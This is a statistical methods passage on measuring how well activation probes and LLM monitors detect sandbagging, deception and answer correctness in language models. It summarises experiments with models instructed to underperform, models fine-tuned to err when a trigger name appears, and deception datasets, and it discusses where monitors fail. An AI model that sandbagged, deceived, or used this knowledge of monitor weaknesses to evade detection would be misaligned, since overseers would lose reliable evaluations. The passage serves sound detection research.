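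Selecting by difficulty can also change the mix of tasks. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had a small model attempt 16,700 mathematics problems eight times each, then dropped the problems it solved every time and those with long solutions, which left 5,549. The share from GSM8K rose from 52% to 61%, while the share from MATH, a collection of competition problems, fell from 18% to 7%. A change in AUC after such a filter could come from the problems' difficulty, solution length or source.

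Difficulty can also increase in a step rather than smoothly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for true and false statements reached an AUC of about 1.0 on one factual task but only about 0.8 on a harder one that involved counting in a list of five cities. Most of this drop already appeared with lists of three cities, and longer lists lowered the AUC only a little further. It therefore makes more sense to slice these results by kind of task than by list length, because a graph of AUC against list length would suggest a gradual decline that did not happen.

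### Slices that depend on the label

A slice can mislead if the behaviour the probe should detect also affects which examples end up in the slice. Suppose a model can solve 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. It makes 100 honest and 100 sandbagged attempts at each kind, and every sandbagged attempt fails. A researcher with no other measure of difficulty calls a task hard whenever the attempt failed.

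The "hard" slice now contains all 200 sandbagged attempts, half of them at easy tasks, and the 100 honest failures, only 10 of them at easy tasks. A probe that scores easy tasks 1 and hard tasks 0, and detects nothing else, has an AUC of 0.5 among the truly easy tasks and 0.5 among the truly hard ones. In the "hard" slice, its AUC is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70, because a failure at an easy task is more likely to be deliberate than a failure at a hard one. The "solved" slice has no sandbagged attempts, so its AUC is undefined.

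The AUC of 0.70 reflects a real pattern, since failures on easy tasks do deserve more suspicion, but the researcher could have learned that from a list of easy tasks without a probe. Measuring difficulty on separate honest runs, or with other models, avoids the problem.

Statistical adjustment carries the same risk. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses regression to remove the part of a probe's score that difficulty, length and problem source can predict, then computes the AUC of what remains. This avoids cutting the data into small slices. But if failing makes a response longer, adjusting for length also removes some of the signal. Length is still worth checking, because in one of the paper's pooled evaluations, a simple rule based on length outperformed two probes in all 20 runs.

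### Wrong labels on hard tasks

If evaluators tell a model to underperform and label every wrong answer as sandbagging, many of the positives on hard tasks will be ordinary mistakes, because a model can't withhold the answer to a task it can't solve. The probe's AUC then falls even if the probe detects real sandbagging as well as before.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes such errors as a mixture, in which each labelled class contains some examples of the other. Let *q* be the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, and let *A* be the AUC for real positives. If all the labelled negatives are correct, the formula for label errors from the evaluation-awareness experiment simplifies to

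observed AUC = (1 − *q*)*A* + *q*/2.

With *A* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.75, the observed AUC is 0.60.

A *q* that high is quite possible. It could occur on four-option multiple-choice questions if a model told to underperform gives wrong answers to all the questions it can solve and still guesses on the rest.

| | Easy slice | Hard slice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trying | 95% | 40% |
| Questions it knows | 93% | 20% |
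| Wrong answers when told to underperform | 98% | 80% |
| Share of these that are honest mistakes (*q*) | 5% | 75% |
| Observed AUC if the true AUC is 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The probe seems to fail on hard questions, but only the labels have changed.

It helps to keep only questions that the model answers correctly when it tries, though one correct answer may be a lucky guess. In the hard slice, this would lower *q* from 75% to 43% and raise the observed AUC to 0.73. Requiring correct answers in three independent attempts would lower *q* to about 4% and raise the observed AUC to 0.88. The resulting slice is smaller and contains only the hard questions that this particular model knows.

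Solving the formula for *A* is less reliable because the result is sensitive to *q*. With an observed AUC of 0.60, the true AUC is 0.70 if *q* is 0.5, 0.90 if *q* is 0.75 and 1.00 if *q* is 0.8. Solving for *A* also magnifies sampling error. At *q* = 0.75, a standard error of 0.05 in the observed AUC becomes 0.20 in *A*.

Comparisons between probes within a slice are safer. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with showing that the scoring rule with the best AUC on corrupted labels is also the best on clean ones. This follows from the formula, because a higher *A* always means a higher observed AUC. But the differences between probes shrink. At *q* = 0.75, true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 appear as 0.60 and 0.575.

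This assumes that mislabelled examples score like ordinary negatives. They may not, because the model was told to underperform whether or not it could follow the instruction. A probe that detects the instruction will also give honest mistakes high scores, as Kumar found with models that answered correctly despite being told to lie. At *q* = 0.75, even a perfect sandbagging probe could reach an AUC of only 0.625, so an observed 0.90 would suggest that the probe detects the instruction.

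A probe can help find bad labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked at sentences that a standard dataset labels as grammatical but that their probes scored as ungrammatical. Most were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 random sentences from the dataset, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect probe would have an AUC of 0.75. But the models make mistakes too, and in an earlier check, human speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

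### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Detection does not always get worse on hard tasks. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They wanted to detect the Bob behaviour without seeing any examples of it first.

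They trained truth probes at every layer and fitted a normal distribution to the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions. The further an example's scores lay from the centre of this distribution, the more anomalous they considered it. They tested the detector on Bob's hard questions against Alice's hard questions, so it could not succeed just by recognising hard questions. The average AUC was 0.95. EleutherAI, where most of this work was done, adds that the AUC was close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned the Bob behaviour strongly.

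The gap between 0.95 and 0.99 may again come partly from labels. If the model still answers like Alice on 10% of Bob's prompts, and the detector scores those prompts as normal, an AUC of 0.99 drops to 0.94.

The AUC also doesn't reflect a practical problem that Mallen and colleagues point out. A detector fitted to easy questions may score every hard question as anomalous, even when the answer is honest. It could still rank answers within the hard slice very well, while a threshold chosen on easy questions flags almost all of them.

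In the original version, the name alone revealed the behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each behaviour and tested with names that the detector had not seen. Its best method, which also had access to the unlabelled test examples, had a mean AUC of 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper excluded combinations of model and dataset where the model had never learned to behave differently for Bob, which is sensible because the exclusion depends on the model's behaviour and not on how well the detector did.

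Their difficulty slices also unintentionally split some datasets by label. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy slice and "false" for over 99% of the hard slice. The population dataset had the same problem because its questions are about whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, and small cities count as hard. The answer tends to be yes for large cities and no for small ones.

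A detector fitted to the easy slice was therefore trained on almost no normal examples with the answer "false". That may explain why all methods did poorly on SciQ in EleutherAI's tests with Mistral, but it cannot be the only reason, since the population dataset was among the easier ones for the same model.

Some hard slices also leave a probe little to find. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions to recognise correct answers, then tested them on Bob's hard questions. For comparison, they computed a ceiling, the AUC of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's prompts, and a floor, the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's own answers. They report the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

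(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On average, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between the floor and ceiling AUCs. The ceiling on hard questions was 0.99 for sentiment but only 0.60 for modular arithmetic, so an AUC of 0.60 would be poor for sentiment but as good as one could expect for modular arithmetic. The fraction recovered becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. For questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, so a method whose AUC was about 0.04 below the floor scored −93%.

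### Detecting sandbagging on harder tasks

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type with a language model that read the tested model's reasoning. Both were used to detect sandbagging in models told to sandbag. On simple questions, mostly multiple-choice, the probe did consistently well, while the language model got worse as the questions got harder. The language model had apparently solved the easy questions itself and treated wrong answers as suspicious, which only works for questions it can solve.

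The researchers then used 78 computer-security exercises. The language model's AUC was 0.74. The probe's was 0.97 when they averaged its scores over tokens and 0.99 when they used the highest token score. With that score and a threshold set on everyday chat, the probe caught 88% of sandbagged attempts and flagged 2% of honest ones.

The exercises also involved a larger model, a different instruction and many steps of tool use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. An attempt counted as sandbagging only if the model had solved the exercise without the instruction and failed with it, which left 17 positives. With so few positives, the standard error of the 0.74 is at least 0.07, however many honest attempts there are.

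The labelling rule is better than counting every failure, but a model can still meet it by chance. A model that solves an exercise half the time and ignores the instruction would succeed in the first run and fail in the second 25% of the time. Several honest runs per exercise would reduce this error.

### Correctness and self-judgement

A probe may also seem to fail on hard questions because it detects something that usually correlates with the label. Lu studied probes for whether an answer is correct. Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so such a probe might detect the model's judgment instead of correctness.

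To separate the two, Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models and picked one right and one wrong answer. He then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only the pairs for which it was fairly confident both times. He took the activations from the end of the answer, before asking the model what it believed. The important slice contains the conflicts, which are correct answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses.

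On the conflicts, the labels for correctness and self-judgement are opposites, so a score that ranks a pair correctly for one ranks it incorrectly for the other. With ties counted as half, the score's two AUCs therefore add up to 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses the same identity in a game where a model deceives its rivals. A probe fitted to episodes with allies, where the model's action matched the truth, had an AUC of 0.006 for truth in episodes with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the action.

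Lu trained probes only on correctness, using either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, and tested each probe on conflicts from the other subject, where answers were either wrong but endorsed or correct but rejected. In all eight tests, the probes scored the wrong but endorsed answers higher more often than not, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874, which correspond to AUCs of 0.433 to 0.126 for correctness.

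He also estimated one direction for self-judgement and another for correctness. The self-judgement direction transferred with AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928 for its own label, and the correctness direction transferred with AUCs of 0.167 to 0.441. The two AUCs for each model don't add up to 1 because they come from different scores. For example, one model had AUCs of 0.776 and 0.441.

The conflict slice is useful for finding out what a probe detects, but its AUCs don't measure the probes' general performance, because Lu used the label itself to select the slice. Any score that follows self-judgement has to look bad there. Based on Lu's counts, a probe that read the yes-or-no self-judgement perfectly and nothing else would have an AUC for correctness of 0.55 to 0.75 over all the answers he kept, and exactly 0 on the conflicts.

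Self-judgement could also produce a misleading difference in AUC between easy and hard questions. Suppose a model endorses 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones on easy questions, but 80% and 70% on hard questions. The perfect self-judgement probe would have an AUC for correctness of 0.775 on the easy slice and 0.55 on the hard one. Someone might conclude that its signal weakens as questions get harder, although it detects self-judgement perfectly in both slices.

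### Different probes for different tasks

If one probe does well on some tasks and badly on others, using several may be better. Natarajan and colleagues tested this idea on their ten deception datasets, where the default probe's AUCs ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 with a mean of 0.689. They trained new probes on the same facts but with different pairs of system prompts, including 16 pairs that each described one type of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or forgery.

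| Dataset | Default probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Pressure to deny known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Individual responses suggest a reason for the inverted ranking in the last row. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on outright lies scores it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

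A single probe, chosen for all ten datasets using separate validation data, had a mean AUC of 0.721. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. But these probes were chosen by their AUCs on the test data, so 0.797 is an optimistic estimate, which the paper acknowledges by calling it a post-hoc ceiling.

Chance could account for part of the gain. If 16 independent probes all had a true AUC of 0.5, the highest measured AUC would average 0.57 on a dataset with 84 honest and 125 deceptive responses. The real probes are strongly correlated, so chance probably adds less than this. Chance cannot explain a gain of 0.323 on known facts, but it might explain much of the smaller gains.

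Two further checks suggest that the differences between probes are partly real. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the probe chosen as best on one half also came first on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But on the dataset about doubling down, the probes' rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so the gain of 0.162 there is less certain than it looks. Averaging the chosen probes' AUC on the other halves would give the most direct estimate of the real gain.

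For the other check, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe designed for a type was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the default probe in 12. Because the type determined the choice of probe before anyone saw a test AUC, this is better evidence for specialised probes than the 0.797. But the effect is uneven, and on several types many of the probes did well. The responses were also synthetic, and real deception may not fit into one type.

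Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large number of features, most of them inactive, make better probes possible. On each of 113 datasets, they chose the method with the highest validation AUC and reported its test AUC, so the test data did not influence the choice. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes among the candidates. Under normal conditions, the autoencoder probes had the highest validation AUC on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

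Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many autoencoder probes by test AUC could have led them to the opposite conclusion. In their comparison, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. An earlier report that found such probes slightly better had used only one dataset, and they suggest that it may have been one of the few where such probes do better. A study of a single task covers only one slice, and readers can't tell how typical that slice is.

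This method works only if the validation data resemble the test data. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on altered text, such as translations, they instead compared two methods chosen in advance. Someone monitoring for an unfamiliar kind of deception also lacks validation data that resemble the test data.

### False finds

Slicing can make a useless probe look good, because anyone who looks at enough slices will find one with a high AUC by chance. Suppose a researcher divides a useless probe's results into 20 slices, each with 20 deceptive and 20 honest responses. The standard error of the AUC in each slice is 0.092, and the highest of the 20 AUCs will average about 0.67. There is a 64% chance that at least one slice's AUC will differ significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level.

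The simplest remedy is to decide on a few slices before looking at the results. Three difficulty bands over the same data would each have about 133 responses per class, with a standard error of 0.035. The researcher should also set the boundaries between the bands in advance, because moving them afterwards is another way to search for a good result.

Testing many slices requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 slices each test uses a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. In the example, a slice would need an AUC above 0.78 or below 0.22 to pass. This makes false positives rare, but a slice with a true AUC of 0.70 would pass only about 17% of the time. With three bands, the same correction requires an AUC above about 0.585, so a weaker signal can pass if it extends across a whole band.

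Finding that one slice is significant and another is not doesn't show that they differ. The difference needs its own test. If the slices contain different examples, the test statistic is

*z* = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

*Intention Collapse* (2026) reports that a probe on Mistral's activations has an AUC of 0.57 on GSM8K (95% interval 0.37 to 0.79) and 0.86 on ARC, a set of science questions (0.75 to 0.95). The interval widths imply standard errors of about 0.107 and 0.051, so *z* for the difference is about 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.015. This is reasonable evidence of a difference if the researcher planned only this comparison, but it would not be significant after a correction for five comparisons. Very unbalanced slices may not allow an interval at all, because some bootstrap samples contain only one class.

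### Shrinking the estimates

Significance tests give a yes-or-no answer, but a reader usually wants to know the likely AUC in a slice. Shrinkage estimates this by moving each result towards the overall mean, and it moves the noisy results furthest. If the true AUCs of the slices have a mean of *M* and a standard deviation of τ, the estimate for a slice is

*M* + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (*A* − *M*).

Suppose a slice has an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.09, the overall mean is 0.52, and τ is 0.05. Shrinkage leaves 0.0025/0.0106 = 0.24 of the slice's distance from the mean, so the estimate is 0.56, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.65. With a standard error of 0.02, the same AUC would shrink only to 0.68.

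The result depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few slices, and the formula assumes that the true AUCs are roughly normally distributed. If a probe is useless on most tasks but excellent on one, shrinkage can hide the exception. When there are enough slices, it is better to shrink each slice's AUC towards the mean of similar slices, for example the mean of the hard tasks if the slice is a hard task.

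Shrinkage also shows when a result is unlikely to be a false find. The default probe's AUCs on Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets have a standard deviation of 0.165 and a typical standard error of only about 0.045, which gives a τ of about 0.16. The AUC of 0.374 on known facts would shrink to about 0.39, which is still clearly an inverted ranking. Sampling error cannot explain such large differences between tasks, but a gain of 0.06 for the best of 16 probes on a small dataset needs confirmation on new examples.
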